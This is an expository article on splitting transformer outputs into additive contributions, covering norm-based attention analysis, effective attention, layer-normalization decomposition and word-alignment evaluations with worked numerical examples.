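# Splitting transformer outputs into additive contributions: norm-based attention analysis, ALTI and related methods, 2020–2023

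## What a transformer layer computes and what it means to split its output

Additive decomposition is a family of techniques for studying transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models. A transformer represents each token of its input (a word or word fragment) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and recomputes these vectors layer by layer. To decompose a vector, an analyst writes it as a sum in which each term comes from one source, such as an input token or a part of the network, and then checks which terms matter most. Researchers in natural language processing developed most of these methods between 2020 and 2023, including norm-based analysis, GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX. They ran many of their experiments on BERT, a text-encoding model that Google released in 2018, and on other models of its generation.

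The reasons for wanting such a sum, and the difficulties in getting one, both come from the arithmetic of a single layer.

### One layer, step by step

Before the first layer, the model assigns each of a sentence's n tokens a vector with d coordinates (768 in the base version of BERT). We write xᵢ for the vector at position i as it enters a layer. Vectors are rows, so matrices multiply them from the right. When we need to specify the layer, we write xᵢˡ for the vector at position i after layer l, and xᵢ⁰ for the vector before the first layer.

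A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in BERT-base. The equations for a head follow Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Each head has three trained matrices, with bias vectors, that turn a vector x into a query, a key and a value. All three are shorter rows, of d′ coordinates:

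    q(x) = x W_Q + b_Q
    k(x) = x W_K + b_K
    v(x) = x W_V + b_V

To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j. A function named softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

    sᵢⱼ = q(xᵢ) · k(xⱼ) / √d′
    αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The number αᵢⱼ is the attention weight of token j for position i. In BERT, j runs over the whole sentence. In GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and in other models that predict the next token, it runs only over positions up to i. The head averages the values using these weights, and an output matrix W_O brings the average back to d coordinates. Since matrix multiplication distributes over sums, W_O can just as well come before the averaging, and the output of one head is

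    Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),   where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here f(x) is the transformed vector. The original transformer code joins the heads' outputs end to end and applies one large output matrix to the result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that cutting this matrix into one slice per head allows the same output to be written as a sum over heads. With h marking the head and X standing for all the input vectors together:

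    Attnᵢ(X) = Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ) + b_O

The feed-forward network takes one vector, expands it, bends it and shrinks it again:

    FFN(u) = g(u W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out

The nonlinearity comes from the activation function g, which acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT and GPT-2 use a similar but smoother function.

Two further operations tie the parts together. A residual connection adds the input of each part back to its output, so that attention or the feed-forward network only has to supply a change. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a stable range:

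    LN(z) = ((z − μ(z)) / σ(z)) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of z, γ and β are trained vectors, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

Designers have put the normalization in two different places. A post-LN layer, as in BERT, normalizes after each residual addition:

    uᵢ  = LN₁( xᵢ + Attnᵢ(X) )
    x′ᵢ = LN₂( uᵢ + FFN(uᵢ) )

A pre-LN layer, as in GPT-2, normalizes what goes into each part and leaves the addition alone:

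    uᵢ  = xᵢ + Attnᵢ( LN₁(X) )
    x′ᵢ = uᵢ + FFN( LN₂(uᵢ) )

In both designs, uᵢ is the output of the attention block (attention together with its residual connection and normalization) and x′ᵢ is the output of the layer. Where the normalization sits matters a good deal for decomposition, because a pre-LN layer carries xᵢ to x′ᵢ through additions alone, while a post-LN layer recentres and rescales it twice. Early transformers were post-LN. Modern ones consistently normalize first, according to Ferrando and colleagues, and some, such as Llama 2, use a simplified normalization that doesn't subtract the mean.

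After the last layer, a language model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. (GPT-2 normalizes the vector once more first.) The results are the logits, one score per possible next token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

### When a sum survives the next operation

An additive decomposition of a vector y is an equation

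    y = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

in which each contribution vector c has a source attached to it. The formula for Attnᵢ(X) is already one: it has a term for every pair of a head and a token, plus the bias b_O.

A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The hard part is keeping track of which source each term came from after the next operation. Suppose y = a + b, where a comes from the word "cat" and b from the word "sat". If the next operation multiplies y by a matrix W, then (a + b)W = aW + bW, and each word still has its own term. If the operation also adds a bias, the bias belongs to neither word, so the analyst has to keep it as a separate term or divide it between the words by some rule, but either way the terms still add up to the output.

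Now suppose the next operation is ReLU, and a and b are the numbers 3 and −2. Their sum is 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU to each term separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1. One can still divide the output of 1 between the words as 3 and −2, as 1 and 0, or as a half each. All of these splits add up correctly and ReLU gives no reason to prefer one, so an exact sum is not enough to justify a particular split.

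Three operations in the layer equations cause this problem, and the first is the softmax. If two tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of one half. Adding a third token with the same score lowers every weight to one third. The third token has shrunk the other two tokens' terms in the sum, but its own term doesn't include this effect. The usual remedy is to freeze the weights, treating the values the model computed for this particular sentence as constants. Attention then splits exactly, but the decomposition covers only what reached position i through the weights and leaves out how the weights were computed.

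Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation σ of the whole vector, which depends on all the terms together. Let a = (4, 0) and b = (0, 2), and ignore γ and β. The sum (4, 2) has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so it normalizes to (1, −1). Normalizing a and b separately gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which sum to zero. Freezing works here too, and only σ needs to be frozen because subtracting the mean is already linear. If both terms use the σ of the full sum, a becomes (2, −2) and b becomes (−1, 1), which add up to the correct (1, −1). In general, as Ferrando and colleagues note, layer normalization is a matrix multiplication plus a constant once σ is treated as fixed.

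The activation function is the hardest part to split. Analysts can also replace it with constants, but several choices of constants are reasonable, and they lead to different contributions for the same output.

### By token or by component

The double sum in Attnᵢ(X) allows two groupings. Here are some invented numbers for one coordinate of the attention output at the last word of "the cat sat", in a layer with two heads and no bias:

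| | "the" | "cat" | "sat" | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total for the token | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Adding up each column gives a token-wise decomposition, which assigns 0.3 to "cat". Adding up each row gives a component-wise decomposition, which assigns 0.8 to head 1. Both are correct, but each loses information. The column total for "cat" doesn't show that two heads contribute to it with opposite signs, and the row totals don't show which words the heads drew on.

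A token-wise split is hard to extend over many layers. By layer 5, four rounds of attention have mixed other words into the vector at the position of "cat", so a token-wise split within that layer assigns contributions to positions rather than to input words. To trace them back to the input words, the analyst also has to split the vectors coming into each earlier layer, dealing with the three awkward operations every time. A component-wise split is much easier to extend in a pre-LN model, because unrolling the residual additions gives the last layer's vector exactly as xᵢ⁰ plus the output of every attention part and every feed-forward network, without freezing anything.

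### Attention weights as explanations

Before this work, many papers presented heat maps of attention weights as explanations of what a model had done. At each position, a transformer computes an attention weight for each token, and these weights are positive and add up to 1. They need no extra computation and are easy to read as a heat map over a sentence.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption that attention weights explain predictions, mostly on text classifiers with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network (a BiLSTM). They reasoned that if the weights were explanatory, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of how much the output changes with a small change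 in each word averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a newsgroup task it was around 0.1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the original weights fell mainly on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", with the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest weight in a text classifier to zero and rescaled the rest. For their main recurrent model, neither this nor doing the same to a random weight changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset. They concluded that the weights are only noisy predictors of importance.

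Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights one example at a time, without training a model that would compute the altered weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded in training such models, which supports a good part of the original claim. But the substitute weights did worse than the original ones when used as fixed weights in a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. The F1 score on IMDB was 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights, and two of the other three datasets showed a similar gap. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that uniform weights did almost as well as trained ones on two news datasets, so those datasets could not settle the question. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) raised the same doubt about text classification generally. Some of the disagreement was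 over the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can offer one of several plausible accounts of a prediction, and agreed that anyone looking for the single faithful account should hesitate to rely on it.

None of these three papers tested a transformer, and Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple projection of each word's own embedding, the correlation on IMDB rose to about 0.65. When Serrano and Smith removed the network below the attention layer, the weights generally did as well as gradients. These results suggest that attention weights are most misleading when the vectors they weight already contain information from neighbouring words. This seems likely to apply to transformers too, where the vectors contain such information from the second layer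 on.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides in this dispute argued mainly from experiments. The decomposition methods start instead from the formula for a head, in which αᵢⱼ multiplies f(xⱼ), so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of the product αᵢⱼf(xⱼ). *Order in the Court* (2021) lists their method among the attempts to repair attention-based explanation after Jain and Wallace's critique.

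A second line of research is based on the same equations. It takes the residual-stream view, in which the vector at each position is a running sum to which every attention head and every feed-forward network adds its output. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial, covers the two lines in separate sessions, with norm-based analysis, ALTI and DecompX in one and the residual stream in the other. Yet a method that splits a transformer's vectors into sums already contains much of the residual-stream view, which raises the question of how close the work of 2020 to 2023 came to that view.

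## Splitting an attention head's output by token

Moving the output matrix inside the average turns the output of an attention head into a sum over tokens:

    yᵢ = ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ) ) W_O = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),   where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Kobayashi and colleagues built their method on this rewriting, which is exact because it only moves brackets. The term αᵢⱼf(xⱼ) is the contribution vector of token j to position i. Apart from the bias, f multiplies x by W_V W_O, which researchers who take the residual-stream view also study.

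Although the bias b_V doesn't come from any token, the formula doesn't need a separate term for it. The attention weights add up to 1, so the bias adds the same vector, b_V W_O, to every output of the head, and the formula divides that vector among the tokens in proportion to their weights.

To turn each contribution vector into a score, Kobayashi and colleagues take its length, or norm. Because the weight is positive, the score is the weight multiplied by the length of the transformed vector:

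    ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

An invented head with three tokens and two coordinates shows how much the second factor can matter:

| Token | Weight | f(x) | Contribution vector | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.27, 0.6) | |

Ranking the tokens by norm reverses their order by weight, although A would look dominant on a heat map of the weights. Dropping A's term only moves the output from (0.27, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.6), while dropping C's term moves it to (0.27, 0.2). The norms add up to 0.75, more than the output's length of 0.66, because the vectors point in different directions. Later researchers proposed other scores because a norm ignores direction.

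### Several heads at once

In a layer with several heads, the contribution of token j is the sum of its vectors from all the heads:

    cᵢⱼ = Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ)

Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' vectors to get cᵢⱼ, then take the norm ‖cᵢⱼ‖. They leave out the output bias b_O, a fixed vector that does not affect how tokens interact.

Summing a token's contributions across heads and then taking the norm can give a different result from taking each head's norm and then summing, because heads can cancel each other. Suppose one head contributes (0.3, 0) for a token and another contributes (−0.3, 0.1). The sum is (0, 0.1), with a norm of 0.1, but the separate norms add up to about 0.62. The sum of the norms is never less than the norm of the sum, and the two are equal only when all the vectors point the same way. Later parts of the network receive only the summed vector, so its norm is the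 better measure of what a token contributes to the layer's attention output. The separate norms show how large the token's contribution is through each head, even if another head cancels it.

In a translation experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues added the heads' vectors before taking the norm. For their layer-by-layer BERT figures, they instead averaged the norms of the 12 heads, so those figures don't reflect any cancellation between heads.

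### Vector lengths in BERT

If all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length, the norms of the weighted vectors would be proportional to the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how far BERT-base departs from this, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence has two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, with an average of 122. BERT's input format adds a special token, CLS, at the start and a separator, SEP, after each paragraph. These tokens have vectors and receive attention like any word.

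Across the model's 144 heads, the coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) averaged 0.22, so the norm typically lies between 0.78 and 1.22 times its mean. Some heads vary much more. In the most variable head, in layer 2, the norm ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Most of this variation comes from the trained matrices in f, which do more than the input vectors x to determine which tokens end up with short vectors. The input vectors have more similar lengths, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, probably because the previous layer ends with a normalization. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, f stretched vectors at least 1.8 times as much in some directions as in others.

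A spread of 22 percent would rarely change the ranking of two tokens when one has ten times the weight of the other. The norms change the picture because short vectors tend to occur where the weights are large. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this with rank correlations, where −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other:

| Token type | Correlation between weight and ‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|
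| SEP | −0.69 |
| CLS | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The paper's main text describes these numbers as correlations between α and ‖f(x)‖, but an appendix describes them as correlations between α and the product ‖αf(x)‖. The main text is almost certainly right. Weights vary far more than vector lengths, so for ordinary tokens the product should rise with the weight, and a correlation of −0.06 would make no sense.

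Special tokens and punctuation marks are also among the most frequent tokens in BERT's training data, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether frequency matters for other words. They ranked the vocabulary from most to least frequent and averaged each token's attention weight and transformed-vector norm, ‖f(x)‖, over all the heads. Frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with ‖f(x)‖ and at 0.06 with the weight, so rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors but don't get noticeably more attention. Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. This suggests that BERT reduces the contribution of common words mostly through shorter vectors, which an analysis of weights alone would miss. Because the results are averaged over heads, some individual heads could still reduce it through their weights.

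### Attention to the separator token

The result for SEP bears on a puzzling finding by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token input would get about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP is a "no-op", which a head uses when its function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, the direct objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. A head needs such an option because the softmax makes its attention weights add up to 1, so it can't ignore every token at once. Clark and colleagues doubted another explanation, that SEP collects information about the paragraph for other positions to read, because at SEP's own position the heads put over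 90 percent of their attention on the two separators and so take in very little of the paragraph.

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed how sensitive BERT's training loss is to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, the loss was hardly sensitive to the weights on SEP. This shows that attention to SEP has little effect, but it doesn't explain how a head can put most of its weight on a token and still take almost nothing from it.

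In most heads, SEP has a large average attention weight but a short transformed vector, so the product is small. Kobayashi and colleagues found that CLS, periods and commas also generally contribute little despite their large weights. They take this as support for the no-op reading. It is good support because it is based on the terms the head actually adds up and agrees with a test that used a different quantity.

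SEP can still be important to the head when its contribution vector is small. A weight of 0.6 on SEP leaves only 0.4 for the other tokens, and a no-op requires keeping their weights low. Because the decomposition treats the attention weights as fixed, it doesn't count this effect as part of SEP's contribution.

### A test on word alignment

The BERT experiments show that weights and norms disagree, but they include no outside standard for deciding which is more informative. Translation provides one, because people have marked by hand which source and target words translate each other. A translation model has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation word by word. In each decoder layer, one attention sublayer takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. The formula Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) applies there too, with j running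 over the source words. If a large contribution means that a target word depends on a source word, the largest contributions should match the hand-marked links.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and four heads per layer, using five random seeds. They fed it reference translations so that its target words matched the annotated ones, then linked each target word to the source word with the largest weight or the largest norm. To combine the heads in a layer, they added the weights for the weight-based method and the vectors for the norm-based method. The test set has 508 sentence pairs.

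The usual score is the alignment error rate (AER), which *SpeechAlign* (2023) defines as follows. Annotators mark a set S of sure links and a larger set P of possible links, which includes all of S and some ambiguous ones. If A is the set of links that a method proposes, then

    AER = 1 − ( |A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P| ) / ( |A| + |S| )

Suppose the annotators marked 8 sure links and a method proposes 10 links, of which 6 are sure and 1 more is merely possible. The AER is 1 − (6 + 7) / (10 + 8), or about 28 percent, and lower is better. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) still uses this formula, but *WSPAlign* (2023) treats AER as a secondary measure because it favours precision over recall.

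There is also a choice of decoding step. When the decoder has just read "a" and is about to write "student", its attention could relate to either word. Kobayashi and colleagues found that earlier layers mostly pick out the source word for the word just read (German "ein") and later layers the source word for the next one ("Schüler"). They therefore scored two settings, one aligning each step with the output word and the other with the input word. AER in percent, averaged over the five seeds, was:

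| | By weight | By norm |
|---|---|---|
| Output word, average over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Output word, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Input word, average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Input word, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

For comparison, they cite figures for two established alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0), from Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*.

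The norms do better than the weights in every row. They also did better when Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model with eight heads per layer, scoring 43.4 against 49.3 for the output word and 26.3 against 38.7 for the input word. But the choice between output and input word matters more than the choice of measure. Switching from the output word to the input word lowers the best weight-based score by 18 points, while switching from weights to norms lowers it by 5 or 6.

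In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) took a similar view of the decoding step but used attention weights. Aligning with the input word at the third decoder layer, they reached an alignment error rate (AER) of 20.9 for German to English, better than the 25.0 with norms. Good alignments therefore don't require norms, though this doesn't show that weights are better, because the models were trained differently. The evidence for norms comes from comparisons within a single trained model.

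Norms could also help to choose a layer without hand-made alignments. Choosing the layer with the largest average norm gave the best layer for the input word, but a layer with an AER of 83.0 for the output word. Kobayashi and colleagues left this difference for future work.

### Why the weights misalign words

Much of the gap between weights and norms comes from the end-of-sentence token, which in this translation model often gets the largest weight but has a short transformed vector, much like SEP in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues treated a word linked to this token as unaligned, and they believe earlier researchers removed the token before computing alignments. Removing it would probably correct some of the same errors without using norms.

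Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied these errors using the same corpus and test set. Of the errors in the weight-based alignments, 60.6 percent in the best layer for the output word and 38.7 percent in the best layer for the input word aligned a word with the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark. The value vectors of the end-of-sentence token were close to zero in every head. When they trained the model with five seeds, this was true of the end-of-sentence token in four cases and the final punctuation mark in the other.

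Ferrando and Costa-jussà explain this by noting that the decoder then adds the attention output to a vector that already represents the translation so far. When the decoder attends to a token with a near-zero value vector, it takes little from the source and relies on the words it has already produced. In one example, the reference translation contains "ladies and gentlemen", and the model predicts "gentlemen" largely from "ladies" while putting most of its attention on the final tokens. To check their explanation, they added noise to the source embeddings and measured how much the prediction's probability varied. The variation was related to the length of the attention output, as it should be if their explanation is correct.

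An annotator would link "gentlemen" to the German "Kollegen", so AER counts the model's behaviour here as a mistake. But if the model relied on "ladies", a method that finds little contribution from the source is correct. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) similarly found that, on a Chinese-to-English task, a gradient method did better than attention weights on a measure of fidelity to the model but worse on AER. The alignment results are therefore good evidence that norms filter out uninformative tokens, but only indirect evidence that norms describe how the model reaches its predictions.

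### Comparison with gradients

Gradients are the main alternative to weights for measuring how one token affects another. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that plain gradients have the same defect as weights. In a sum b = Σⱼ kⱼaⱼ, the derivative of b with respect to aⱼ is kⱼ, however large or small aⱼ is. In an attention head, aⱼ is f(xⱼ) and kⱼ is αᵢⱼ, so the derivative is just the attention weight. For the three invented tokens, the derivatives would again be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

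The argument is correct for a sum with fixed weights, and Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a linear example for simplicity. In a real attention head, the gradient with respect to xⱼ also passes through the softmax, so it includes the effect of xⱼ on the weights, which the norms leave out. Many gradient methods also multiply the gradient by the input, so their scores depend on the input's magnitude. For example, *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) scores a source word by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient of the output word's probability, averaged over noisy copies of the input.

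Ding and colleagues' gradient method reached an alignment error rate (AER, lower is better) of 36.4 for German to English with a transformer. Kobayashi and colleagues describe their norms as better than this method, but they base the claim on their result for aligning the input word (25.0). Ding and colleagues aligned the output word, and in that setting the norms reached only 41.4. An older score that uses only the size of the gradient also got 36.4 with the same averaging, so multiplying by the embedding did not lower the error.

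Ding and colleagues point to a different weakness of attention weights. Suppose two translations of a sentence are identical until a certain word. The decoder computes its weights before it chooses that word, so the weights are the same for both translations, even if the two words come from different parts of the source. The vectors f(xⱼ) are also the same, so norms have this weakness too. Gradients avoid it because the analyst computes them for a particular output word.

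### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had already proposed a correction to attention weights that accounts for the transformed vectors. They found that in a long enough sequence, different weights can give a head exactly the same output, so the output doesn't determine the weights.

If the transformed vectors of a sequence are the rows of a matrix T, a row of attention weights a gives the output aT. Each transformed vector is computed from a value vector with d′ coordinates (64 in BERT-base), so the rank of T is at most d′. If the sequence has more than d′ tokens, some combination of the rows, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Adding those coefficients to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Brunner and colleagues also show that, once a sequence has more than d′ + 1 tokens, some of the altered rows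 of weights still contain only positive values that add up to 1, so infinitely many valid attention patterns produce the same output.

Effective attention is what remains of the weights after removing the part that has no effect on the output. In technical terms, one subtracts from a its projection onto the left null space of T, the set of all coefficient rows that T turns into zero. The invented head from before can serve as an example, since it has three tokens and only two coordinates. Forty times A's vector, minus four times B's, plus C's gives zero:

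    40 · (0.1, 0) − 4 · (1, 1) + 1 · (0, 4) = (0, 0)

Removing the part of the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) that lies along (40, −4, 1) leaves about (0.02, 0.27, 0.08), which still produces the output (0.27, 0.6). Token A's share is close to zero, as it was with the norms. But B now ranks above C, even though C has the largest norm, because effective attention doesn't multiply the corrected weights by the lengths of the vectors. The new coefficients add up to only 0.37, and in other cases some can be negative.

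On Wikipedia text from the same source as Clark and colleagues' data, the method removed the peak of attention to SEP in BERT's middle layers. Brunner and colleagues concluded that this attention was irrelevant to the output, which fits the no-op hypothesis. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compared effective attention with raw attention in BERT on several language-understanding tasks. They also found effective attention less associated with SEP, and recommended it over the raw weights.

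Effective attention's main drawback is that it depends on the length of the input. In BERT-base, it was identical to ordinary attention for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from it as sequences grew longer. In a 30-token sentence, effective attention would normally leave a large weight on a SEP token unchanged, even if the token's vector was very short. Kobayashi and colleagues use this point to argue for norms, which differ from the weights at any length. They add that effective attention captures only whether a weight cancels out, while a norm also reflects how much each vector is scaled.

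Others have questioned the theory itself. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them from queries and keys. The dimension of the key vectors also affects whether the output determines the weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention is no longer a probability distribution and proposes a version that is.

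Brunner and colleagues' result shows that even the simplest additive decomposition has more than one exact answer. Ordinary and effective attention multiply the same vectors f(xⱼ) by different coefficients, and both sums equal the head's output. Norm-based analysis uses the coefficients the model computed, which is a sensible choice, but the output alone doesn't determine it.

### What the sum leaves out

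With frozen weights, the contribution vectors don't show why a token got its weight. A weight of 0.7 on token A could mean that its key matches the query well, or only that the other keys match it even less, and the contribution vector would be the same in both cases. To tell these apart, an analyst has to look at the scores before the softmax.

The sum also covers only the attention output, not the residual connection or the rest of the layer. A token that dominates the attention output may therefore have very little effect on the layer as a whole. For example, if xᵢ is 20 times as long as everything attention adds to it, even the largest contribution vector barely changes the result.

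## Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

BERT adds each layer's attention output to the layer's input through a residual connection, then applies layer normalization to the sum before passing it to the rest of the layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) extended norm-based analysis to the output of this whole attention block, uᵢ.

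The residual connection needs no new mathematics, because it is already an addition. With cᵢⱼ as the contribution vector of token j, summed over heads, the vector that enters the normalization is

    zᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

The token at position i contributes to this sum twice, through xᵢ and, when the position attends to itself, through cᵢᵢ.

### Splitting the normalization

With σ frozen at its value for the whole input, layer normalization splits a sum of pieces, z = z₁ + … + zₘ, into one term per piece, each multiplied by the trained vector γ (the gain):

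    LN(z) = ((Σₖ zₖ − Σₖ μ(zₖ)) / σ(z)) ⊙ γ + β
          = Σₖ g(zₖ) + β,   where g(zₖ) = ((zₖ − μ(zₖ)) / σ(z)) ⊙ γ

Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of layer normalization. Each piece loses its own mean, but all the pieces share the standard deviation of the whole sum. Applied to the attention block, the law gives

    uᵢ = g(xᵢ) + g(cᵢᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} g(cᵢⱼ) + β

Kobayashi and colleagues describe this decomposition as free of approximation, and its terms do sum exactly to uᵢ for any input. But because σ is held fixed, no term includes a token's effect on σ, which scales every term.

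The 2021 equations omit the attention output bias b_O. Including it would add a term g(b_O), which varies by position because σ does. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) also moves the value bias b_V out of the tokens' terms and into a separate bias vector. Both versions add up to the same output, but they can give a token different norms.

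A pre-LN layer like GPT-2's normalizes each token's vector separately before attention mixes them, so the tokens in a single attention block don't share a scale. The problem of a shared scale returns when an analyst splits one of those vectors into contributions from earlier layers, or splits the final vector that GPT-2 normalizes before computing its logits.

### The context-mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues wanted to know how much of uᵢ comes from other tokens. They put the terms into two groups, one for the context and one for the token's own vector, and compared the lengths of the two group sums. The result is the context-mixing ratio:

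    rᵢ = ‖Σ_{j≠i} g(cᵢⱼ)‖ / ( ‖Σ_{j≠i} g(cᵢⱼ)‖ + ‖g(xᵢ) + g(cᵢᵢ)‖ )

The ratio ranges from 0, when the block's output contains nothing from other tokens, to 1, when it contains nothing from the token's own vector. The formula leaves out β, which belongs to neither group.

As an example, take a vector with four coordinates and a gain of 1 in each, and suppose that all of the attention output comes from other tokens. The sum of the two parts has a standard deviation of √6.5, or about 2.55, so the normalization divides both parts by 2.55:

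| | Before | After | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual part | (3, −1, −2, 0) | (1.18, −0.39, −0.78, 0) | 1.47 |
| Attention part | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.39, 0.39, −0.39, −0.39) | 0.78 |
| Sum | (4, 0, −3, −1) | (1.57, 0, −1.18, −0.39) | 2.00 |

The mixing ratio is 0.78 / (0.78 + 1.47), or 0.35. It was also 0.35 before the normalization, because the shared scale cancels. Layer normalization can therefore change the ratio only through centring or the gain. Centring has no effect here because both parts already have a mean of zero. If the gain were 0.5 instead of 1 in the second and fourth coordinates, where the attention part is relatively large, the ratio would fall to 0.30.

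This also makes the ratio less sensitive to the frozen scale than the norms are, because the ratio is the same for any value of σ.

### Contribution is not the effect of removal

Deleting the attention part would change the output by 0.67, which is less than that part's norm of 0.78. The residual part alone has a standard deviation of 1.87, so it normalizes to (1.60, −0.53, −1.07, 0). The distance between this vector and the original output is 0.67.

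The directions differ more than the lengths do. In the first coordinate, the attention part contributes +0.39, yet deleting it raises the output from 1.57 to 1.60. The deletion removes 0.39 but also lowers the scale that the residual part is divided by, which makes the residual part larger.

In an extreme case, the attention part could be an exact copy of the residual part. Each would then contribute half of the normalized output, but deleting either one would not change that output, because layer normalization gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector.

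However, deletion effects don't sum to the output. Deleting the residual part from the example instead moves the output by 1.31, and the two deletion effects sum to (0.53, −0.47, −0.28, 0.22), which is very different from the output. An analyst therefore has to freeze the scale to get contributions that sum to the output, but recompute it to predict what happens when a part is missing.

The gap can be large in a real model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it at the last normalization of GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, they computed the head's frozen-scale contribution to the logit of the correct next token. They then subtracted the head's output from the final vector, recomputed the scale and recorded how much the logit changed. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two numbers differed on average by 49 percent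 of the average size of the deletion effect. They also replaced σ with a constant in every normalization and fine-tuned the model to adapt it to the change, which slightly reduced its accuracy. In that model the gap was zero because the scale couldn't change. A control model fine-tuned with its normalization intact had a gap of 58 percent.

These numbers concern single heads and one logit in a pre-LN model, so they can't be carried over to BERT's attention blocks. An equation from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, helps to explain why the gap can be so wide. Let S be the scale before a head's output is replaced and S′ the scale afterwards, and suppose that nothing else in the network reacts. Then

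    change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's own term

The first term multiplies a small number by the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51 through the head's own term, but the 2 percent rescaling raises it by 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

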